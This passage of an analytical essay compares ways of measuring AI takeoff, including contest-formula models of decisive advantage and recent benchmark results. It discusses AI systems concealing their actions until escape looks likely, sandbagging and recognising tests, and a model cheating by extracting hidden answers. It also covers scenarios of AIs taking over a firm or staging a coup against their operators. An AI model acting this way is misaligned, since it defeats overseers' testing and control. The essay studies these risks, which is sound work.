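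A developer can also use an unreleased model for its own research, which brings in no revenue at first but may matter more than anything it sells. Christiano therefore suggested that cost might be a more robust measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies mostly reinvest what their AI produces. The cost of running a model reflects internal use as well as sales. But a better design can do the same work with less computing, so spending can fall as capability rises.

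A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay proposed watching the share prices of companies such as Google, which might rise as investors anticipate a windfall, even if output doesn't. Share prices can react to a model that a company has withheld if investors hear about it. But they would give no warning of the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears, because investors can't profit from a forecast that everyone will die.

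## Strategic capability and what each consequence requires

World output and revenue are far removed from strategic capability, the quantity behind most fears of a takeover. Unlike the other measures, strategic capability is relative. A model's training loss is the same whatever other models exist, but an army is strong or weak only relative to its opponents. If every army doubled its firepower overnight, firepower would jump but no army would be better placed to win a war. If one army lost its satellites, its rivals' prospects would jump even though they had built nothing.

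### How much a lead is worth

Let A have strength *a* and B have strength *b*, and suppose that:

A's chance of winning = a^k ÷ (a^k + b^k)

The exponent *k* measures how decisive a difference in strength is. A side that is 20 per cent stronger wins 55 per cent of the time if *k* is 1 and 97 per cent of the time if *k* is 20.

| A's strength relative to B's | A wins if k = 1 | A wins if k = 5 | A wins if k = 20 |
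|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 62% | 87% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 71% | 97% |

If A moves down one row every two years, its relative strength rises evenly for eight years. With *k* at 1, the effect on its chance of winning would be hard to notice. With *k* at 20, A goes from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory, and most of the change comes in the middle four years. A small, steady gain in relative strength can therefore reverse the balance of power even though the formula is continuous.

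Alliances can change the balance of power faster than technology can. Suppose *k* is 20 and A, with a strength of 1.2, faces three rivals with a strength of 1 each. If the rivals fight together, with a combined strength of 3, A's chance of winning is about one in 90 million. If they don't cooperate and A can fight them one at a time without losses, its chance of beating all three is about 93 per cent.

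The formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows the value of *k* for a conflict involving advanced AI. The value probably varies a lot between kinds of contest, and it may change within one.

### Nearly as good at everything that matters

In 2018, Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that his colleagues and Christiano disagreed less about whether takeoff would last months or years than about whether any systems before AGI would be "nearly as good as AGI in all strategically relevant capabilities". He considered Bostrom's threshold of superintelligence a poor guide to strategy because it is too high for identifying the first system that could improve itself and too low for identifying one that could dominate the world. He preferred to ask whether an AI can match an average human engineer in at least one messy scientific field, and whether it is strong enough to stop anyone from deploying a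 competing AGI.

Bensinger's question is better than asking whether progress will be gradual, because it specifies which quantity matters. It is also demanding. A predecessor that is 95 per cent as good as its successor at nine relevant skills but useless at the tenth doesn't qualify, because the tenth might decide the conflict.

A system that is 95 per cent as good as its successor at everything may have less than 95 per cent of its successor's strategic effect. If *k* is 20, it would win only about 26 per cent of contests against that successor. Someone could therefore answer yes to Bensinger's question and still expect each new system to dominate the last. How reassuring a yes is depends on how much small differences in capability affect who wins.

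### Thresholds and feedback

Strategic capability can also depend on thresholds. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over whether "slightly worse" systems have slightly smaller effects, and Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that hides what it is doing. In his example, an AI that can conceal 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions will do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, while one that is very sure of concealing everything will act. He thought the first AI might precede the second by only two hours.

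An AI's decision to attempt escape can change abruptly even if its chance of success rises gradually. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, obedience at 60 and getting caught at 0. It will try to escape only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If that estimate rises by 5 points with each new model, from 45 to 65, the first four models never try and the fifth tries whenever it can. Counting escape attempts by the first four models would give no warning of this.

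Yudkowsky thought the people in charge of an AI might behave similarly. If their system could design dangerous machinery, but not well enough to secure a decisive result, demonstrating this would bring them unwelcome attention and little benefit. So they would wait, and outsiders would learn of the ability only when it was good enough to use.

Feedback can also produce a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. There can still be warning if the factor rises gradually. Suppose each improvement people make to an AI leads, through the AI's own work, to *m* further improvements on average, and each of those leads to *m* more. If *m* is below 1, each human improvement accounts for 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) improvements in total, counting itself, which is 2 when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *m*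 rises from 0.5 by 0.1 a year, people measuring how much AI amplifies human research will see this total grow from 2 to 10 in four years, before it becomes unlimited in the fifth. Reactor builders can watch for the same pattern as they add fuel. But if one new design raises *m* from 0.5 to 1.001, there is no such warning.

Growth can also be slow just above the threshold. When *m* is 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes about 693 rounds to double, or more than 13 years if a round takes a week. The difference between 0.999 and 1.001 matters so much in a reactor because each round of neutrons takes a tiny fraction of a second. For AI, the comparison implies a sudden takeoff only if rounds are very short or *m* quickly moves well above 1. When *m* is 1.5, weekly rounds give a doubling time of under two weeks. Christiano's argument that a slower version comes first therefore depends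 on both *m* and the length of a round changing gradually.

### Would somebody have struck earlier?

Christiano answered the fear of a sudden decisive advantage by arguing that somebody would already have used an earlier, weaker system to take the leader's assets. The contest formula partly supports this argument. If *k* is 20, a party that is only 10 per cent stronger than everyone else already wins 87 per cent of the time, so nobody needs to wait for a 20 per cent lead.

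However, the earlier party then ends up dominant. The reply therefore counts against a sudden takeover by the most advanced system, but much less against a takeover by anyone at all.

The earlier party must also be able to control its system, which Yudkowsky doubted, and be willing to use it. In Yudkowsky's picture, the AI that takes over has improved itself and acquired advanced nanotechnology, and the system from six months earlier has far less than 95 per cent of that technology to attack with.

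The holder of a large military advantage may also be unwilling to use it, for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. If the first few holders of an AI advantage are similarly restrained, the first to use one could have a far stronger system than they had.

### Can a gradual takeoff produce a decisive lead?

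In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, could take over the world if it chose to. He worried mainly that an AI with bad aims inside the leading project might take over, and less about ambitious governments. He also hoped that a project with a safe AI might help enforce a ban on unauthorised ones.

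He began by imagining Elo ratings for countries at war, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger side wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. In the contest formula, a 400-point gap means that *a*^k is ten times *b*^k, so *a* must be 12 per cent larger than *b* if *k* is 20, and ten times as large if *k* is 1.

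Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made them obsolete too. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

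Kokotajlo argued that one project can keep such a lead without outpacing the rest of the world combined, because it only has to keep some of its discoveries private. Suppose ten projects each publish half of their discoveries. The leader makes 12 discoveries a month and the other nine make 10 each. Everybody gets the 51 published discoveries, while the leader keeps 6 of its own private and each rival keeps 5. The rivals together discover 7.5 times as much as the leader, but its advantage over each of them grows by one discovery a month.

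He expected secrets to last long enough for this. Spying depends on people and institutions, which he didn't expect to become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought an entire economy leaks much more than a single AI project.

### Replies about money and nations

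Christiano answered that hoarding technology is expensive. Companies sell access to their technology and spend the money on more research, so a project that refuses to sell falls behind in computing power. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors had supported loss-making AI laboratories for years, but this becomes harder as growth speeds up. If the world economy doubles every year, a backer whose wealth doesn't grow has only an eighth of its former share of the economy after three years.

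Another participant suggested that a company could fund its project by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a project that sells nothing.

A commenter also pointed out that the historical examples concern whole countries that are 30 years ahead, while the forecast concerns one company. A better comparison would be to send a single firm back 30 years and ask whether it could make itself, or its country, dominant. It would arrive without the factories, armies and supply chains that gave a modern country its advantage. Another commenter cited the battleship era, when a new design gave its inventor little lasting benefit because every country with the right shipyards copied it and the race started again.

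Christiano agreed with much of Kokotajlo's case about countries. He thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time if progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a firm that captured the United States government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods rather than war, probably after its own AIs had captured the firm.

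### Leads in months, ideas and doublings

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in his argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he said he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. The two can change differently, as distance and time do for two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks.

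Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and everybody else together finds 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everybody else starts to find 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that this effect works strongly against a decisive lead to the extent that takeoff is spread across many projects. He still thought such a lead was more likely during takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change.

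An advantage is easier to judge if we divide the lead time by the time strength takes to double, which gives the lead in doublings. The next table does this for a follower who stays exactly six months behind.

| Time for strength to double | Six-month lead in doublings | Leader's strength relative to follower's | Leader wins if k = 1 | Leader wins if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.025 | 1.02 | 50% | 59% |
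| 4 years | 0.125 | 1.09 | 52% | 85% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.41 | 59% | 99.9% |

Even if growth sped up continuously, a lead that meant little in an ordinary economy could become overwhelming in a fast one. But Kokotajlo's correction shows that a six-month lead may not last. Suppose a project's strength is proportional to the number of ideas it knows, and the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself, hides them, and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. It will eventually know about 11 per cent more than everyone else. This is a lead of 0.15 doublings at any speed of progress, or seven months if knowledge doubles every four years and under two months if it doubles every year.

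Whether an 11 per cent advantage is enough depends on *k*. The leader wins 53 per cent of the time if *k* is 1, 63 per cent if it is 5, and 89 per cent if it is 20. If the leader makes 30 per cent of its discoveries itself, it wins 59, 86 and over 99 per cent of the time for the same values of *k*. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. That is plausible only if small differences are fairly decisive.

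One commenter expected progress in each ability to be uneven, with a burst of easy gains when somebody first pursues it successfully. A lead could then be broad, with a modest advantage in everything, or tall, with an overwhelming advantage in one thing, and counting ideas would not distinguish the two.

### Which measure has to be gradual

People usually draw four practical conclusions from gradual progress: there will be visible warning, there will be time to test safety methods on similar systems, institutions will have time to act, and no single actor will dominate. Each depends on a different quantity. The table gives a rough judgement of whether gradual progress in each measure is enough.

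| Consequence | Compute | Training loss | Usefulness | World output | Strategic capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible warning | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can see the systems | Yes, but late | Only if outsiders can see it |
| Time to test safety methods | No | No | No | No | In part |
| Time for institutions to act | No | No | Only if progress is also slow | Only if it is also slow and comes before the danger | Only if it is also slow and visible |
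| No single dominant actor | No | No | No | No | Only if the leader's margin stays small |

### Visible warning

A smooth curve can be hard to predict. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives the example of sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then level off, which are notoriously hard to extrapolate before the bend. Conversely, a curve that rises in regular steps is discontinuous but easy to predict.

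Two sigmoids can both start at 1 and nearly double every year at first, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they stand at 7.5 and 7.9, a difference few measurements could detect. After ten years they stand at 91 and 506. Both curves are smooth, but the early data couldn't show which one progress was following.

Gradual progress gives warning only if something that people can see and understand changes gradually. Usefulness is the best candidate, because people notice when software starts to do their work. But it is a misleading measure if the most capable systems stay inside the laboratory, or if the dangerous ability is one nobody would pay for. Specialists can see compute and loss, but can infer little from them about how the next system will affect the world.

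Output is a more convincing measure, but it reacts slowly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and notes that AI may have no major effect on the total until it is about to become transformative. For example, if AI's output starts at 0.1 per cent of human output and triples every year, it adds less than one percentage point to growth in each of the first two years, nearly two in the third and five in the fourth. It overtakes human output in the seventh year, so anyone who waits for an unmistakable effect on growth has about three years before that happens.

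People must also respond to the warning. Yudkowsky pointed out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 didn't have to follow a smaller attack with a tenth of the news coverage. He thought that even if they had, the world would have reacted very differently to the two. The Covid pandemic was fairly smooth and locally quite predictable, but governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. He took this as evidence against Christiano's expectation that people would be alarmed in useful ways when AI began to transform the world. His examples show that a proportionate warning can get a disproportionately small response, though not that warnings never help.

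### Time to test safety methods

*Continuity Assumptions* explains how gradual progress would help AI safety researchers. They could first learn from systems that are somewhat superhuman in one field but still bad at planning a catastrophe, and from systems that try to deceive people but do it badly. Researchers might then not have to succeed on the first attempt, or without help, against something far more intelligent than they are.

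This requires gradual change in the abilities that could defeat a safety method, such as deception, and in how systems behave when they have those abilities. A smooth increase in usefulness doesn't guarantee either. Christiano's argument for smoothness applies to what developers try to maximise, which doesn't include deception.

Test results can also improve as the danger grows. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system that partly understands its situation pleases its operators by avoiding some of the actions they would disapprove of. Suppose four successive models misbehave in 10, 6, 2 and 0 per cent of tests. The safety method may be working, or the models may be getting better at recognising tests. To tell which, a researcher would need a separate measure of the models' ability to recognise tests, and that measure would have to rise gradually enough to give useful intermediate cases.

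The safety method may also fail abruptly even if the systems change gradually. A participant in a later debate compared it to the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which got too cold before launch and let hot gas escape, destroying the vehicle. Temperature changes gradually, but a seal either holds or fails. If a safety method failed this way, tests on slightly weaker systems would all succeed, and researchers would learn little from them about the next system unless they also measured how close each test came to failure.

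Developers may skip intermediate systems even if what they *could* build changes gradually. Suppose a dangerous ability develops evenly over a thousandfold rise in compute. A developer that doubles its compute with each model gets nine intermediate systems to study, one that increases it tenfold each time gets two, and one that makes the whole increase in a single step gets none. Researchers also need time to study each system. If a thorough test takes four months and a new model appears every month, the tested model will be several generations old by the time the test is finished.

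### Time for institutions to act

Passing laws and negotiating treaties can take years, so lawmakers and negotiators need progress to be slow as well as smooth. Davidson forecasts a takeoff of about three years, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. On that forecast, progress is smooth, but a law that takes five years to pass would come too late.

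The same problem affects Christiano's test. If output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and growth is steady over those four years, it is about 19 per cent a year from the start. Governments would probably recognise such unusual growth within a year, leaving them about three years before the fastest growth began. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the time from the start of any doubling to the end of all later ones is at most twice the length of that doubling. That gives at most eight years from the start of a four-year doubling and two from the start of a one-year doubling.

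A smooth takeoff may leave less calendar time than a sharp one, according to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. The relevant period doesn't begin or end with human-level AI. Christiano thought there might be only months between AI that is better than people at everything and a "singularity", but he doubted that this interval mattered, because he thought people would already be dead by then if they hadn't solved the safety problem.

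A government that plans by economic output will be misled if AI becomes able to win political struggles before it can transform industry, as in Kokotajlo's scenarios. Compute may give the earliest notice, because a government can count data centres long before anyone trains a model in them. But the government can't tell how much time remains unless it also knows how compute turns into dangerous abilities.

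### No single dominant actor

*Soft-hard takeoff*, a short note that tries to reconstruct Christiano's view, connects gradual progress with a balance of power roughly as follows: the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back somewhat effectively. This reasoning works if "almost as capable" means almost as likely to win, which is true when *k* is 1 but not when it is 20.

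Gradual change in strategic capability isn't enough either, because a country that moves steadily from parity to a 20 per cent lead gains its advantage without any jump. The leader's margin over everyone who might resist it has to stay small. Progress in the best available system can be smooth no matter who has that system or how far behind the second-best is.

Total compute is misleading for a similar reason, because its distribution matters more. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguishes economic from military competition. If AI can do most or all labour, how much AI work a country can run becomes a main source of its economic power, as labour is today. This suggests that a country's economic power would be roughly proportional to its share of the world's computers. Military dominance could come from something more abrupt, such as advanced drone swarms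 or decisive cyber weapons.

An AI advance could also benefit some of those who have it far more than others. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument imagined a program that is no cleverer than a game-playing AI but is excellent at choosing nuclear targets. Many companies could write it, but only the United States, Russia and China could benefit from it, because only they have large arsenals. The first of the three to use it might gain a temporary decisive advantage, although the participant thought that country would be unlikely to risk a first strike. Tracking the program's skill would not reveal this advantage, because the skill itself would be unremarkable.

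A balance of power may not be safe. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that in a fast takeoff, the first safe AI would only need to be strong enough to stop people from building a dangerous one, whereas in a slow takeoff there may be many powerful AIs, some of them dangerous, and the safe ones would have to compete with those while remaining safe. Christiano agreed that neither situation was strictly easier. Kokotajlo came to think that the most plausible disaster was a kind of coup, in which many powerful AI systems act together against the people they work for. This could happen even if no company or country were dominant.

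### Measuring strategic capability before a conflict

An Elo rating is calculated from many games, and a player who loses can play again. Countries seldom fight, never fight under the same conditions twice, and may not survive a war. Kokotajlo's ratings for Germany and Poland are therefore guesses, though reasonable ones in hindsight.

The strengths *a* and *b* are easier to estimate than *k*. Analysts can count computers, weapons and trained staff, and they can observe how many months a follower takes to match the leader's published models. But they have little evidence about *k*, which determines how much a given lead matters. A win by a side that is 20 per cent stronger is less than twice as likely with *k* at 20 as with *k* at 1, so a single war gives little evidence about *k*. Five wins in a row would be about 18 times as likely, but analysts can't repeat a war to collect that evidence.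 War games and tests of particular skills, such as breaking into computers, can partly fill the gap.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review proposed using economic power to set an upper limit on the capability an AI would need to take over the world. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by ordinary military force, without any unproven technique of persuasion or manipulation. Forecasters could start from that point and adjust downwards for easier ways to win. For a lower limit, the commenter suggested looking at the most persuasive people in history, since none of them took over the world, though some came fairly close. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might give one side a decisive advantage and find a separate measure for each. He thought this could bring progress, but accepted that a good overall measure might not exist.

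Both methods become less reliable when the parties have a reason to hide their strength. A government may conceal a weapon until it needs it, and an AI that expects its operators to restrict it may do badly on purpose when they test it. The economic limit is harder to hide from. Others can be fairly sure that an actor is dominant if it controls more than half of the world's output, but they can't be sure that it isn't if it controls 5 per cent.

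## Recent AI models under several metrics

No published test measures the ability to prevail over rivals, but several organisations have tested the same AI models from 2025 and 2026 in very different ways. If a model looks like a sudden advance on one measure and an ordinary advance on another, the difference must come from the measures.

### A scale built from many tests

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks. Since not every model has taken every benchmark, Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and one overall score for each model. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

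In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record when they came out, and it rises by 14 points a year. The line for other models rises by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data from December 2021 onwards, dated the speed-up to April 2024 and estimated growth at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. In both analyses the index speeds up once, in 2024, and its path is nearly straight afterwards.

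Epoch fitted that line just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the model's score is a test of it. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for the release date, with a 90 per cent interval from 162 to 171. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model a score of 167. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose by about 16 points a year.

As with any broad average, a sudden gain on one benchmark out of 40 hardly moves the overall score.

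### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff collect software tasks with answers that a program can check, and pay skilled people to do them against the clock. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. In the version that METR set out in March 2026, the curve is:

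chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model completes 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 70 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 12 hours.

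Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR (2026) gave three doubling times in January. The last column of the table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was then 320 minutes.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
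| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

All three describe overlapping data, and they are what one would expect if progress sped up around 2024, as Epoch's index did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. Linear growth on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's horizon, and an advance that is six months early on the index should also be about six months early on the horizon.

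The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks nearly as much as on the starting date. In January METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or dropped some old ones. These changes cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

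The best models are now close to the limit of METR's test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but this falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks whose solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The curve can also give odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent later.

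In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

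Time horizons vary by the kind of task. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models' horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about once every 20 months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the method to models that are not allowed to write out any reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019. This measure matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because it shows what the model can do without writing any.

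Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's further update of 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

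### When the model cheats

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours.
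- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. This is consistent with Epoch's index, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, scores 162.5.

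METR's usual rule of marking cheating as failure is reasonable for a company that wants honest work. But finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is also an important ability, and a failing mark hides it. Somebody worried about models escaping control might therefore want a separate trend for cheating, which none of the three horizons provides.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

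The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a capability closer to the strategic kind. Its simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take people 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

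The average number of steps completed rose by 38 per cent, while the share of attacks completed rose from zero to nearly a third. All-or-nothing scoring can explain part of the difference. Suppose a model has the same probability of success at every step and stops at its first failure. To average 16 steps, it needs a 95.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and it will finish the attack 22 per cent of the time. To average 22, it needs a 97.6 per cent chance, and it will finish 46 per cent of the time. In this example, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the share of attacks completed.

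The real models finished less often than this, so some of the later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones.

Completed attacks are the better measure for an AI acting alone. But a criminal with some expertise could do the missing steps by hand, so they would already have found Opus 4.6 useful.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether it was better. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer about 27 per cent of the time, and six or more about 26 per cent of the time. The broader departure from the trend is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills and which no model could complete before April 2025.

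The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 departed so sharply from earlier trends in the institute's tests that forecasting had become uncertain. Two models are too few to tell whether the trend line has shifted upwards once or become permanently steeper. Both models had reached the top of the test, so measuring further progress will require harder attacks.

### One model under two test set-ups

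ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out for itself what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores how efficiently systems learn. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it had scores of 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as a proprietary layer that rival developers can't use.

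The 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models, because those models ran on the same harness. The 99.9 per cent may be closer to what OpenAI's customers can get out of the model, since they can use software designed for it. Neither figure is a mistake, but a graph that plots the 99.9 per cent after the earlier models' scores shows an advance more than twice as large as the like-for-like one.

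OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later regard Astra as the model that brought AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it a "meaningful step change", but the foundation denied that a perfect score would prove AGI, because its closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In *AGI has arrived* (September 2026), the newspaper Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that Astra is AGI. His objection concerns the level Astra has reached, which doesn't settle whether the model arrived years ahead of trend or on schedule.

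### How much research AI does and how fast research goes

The 2018 arguments for very rapid progress rested on AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic publishes one measure of this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

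That is a more than 26-fold rise in half a year, but it implies far less about speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double it this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. So Anthropic could consistently report, as it did in its August risk report, that it didn't believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it gets there. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

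METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate of the acceleration was about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. METR credited AI with roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

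This need not contradict the August report, because METR's data include models that finished training after that report. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with the rate otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. The estimates have risen as Anthropic added models, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 documentation to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9.

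Epoch's public scores show a similar acceleration at Anthropic but none across the industry. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But the record among all companies rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, close to its usual rate. Anthropic had been three points behind OpenAI and moved into the lead. Naam makes this point about the public record, and also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4 if the period is extended to the middle of August, because no later Claude in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5 by then.

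Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. METR also warned that its own index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate comparisons with that period. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

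Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index is still the most useful measure of research automation, since it measures results. The share of work that Claude leads leaves out its help with everything else, which seems to produce most of the gain. Staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting, rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

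### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from Zvi. He compares forecasts from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' use of AI. He finds that models reach 80 per cent success on real work tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons derived from Epoch's index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

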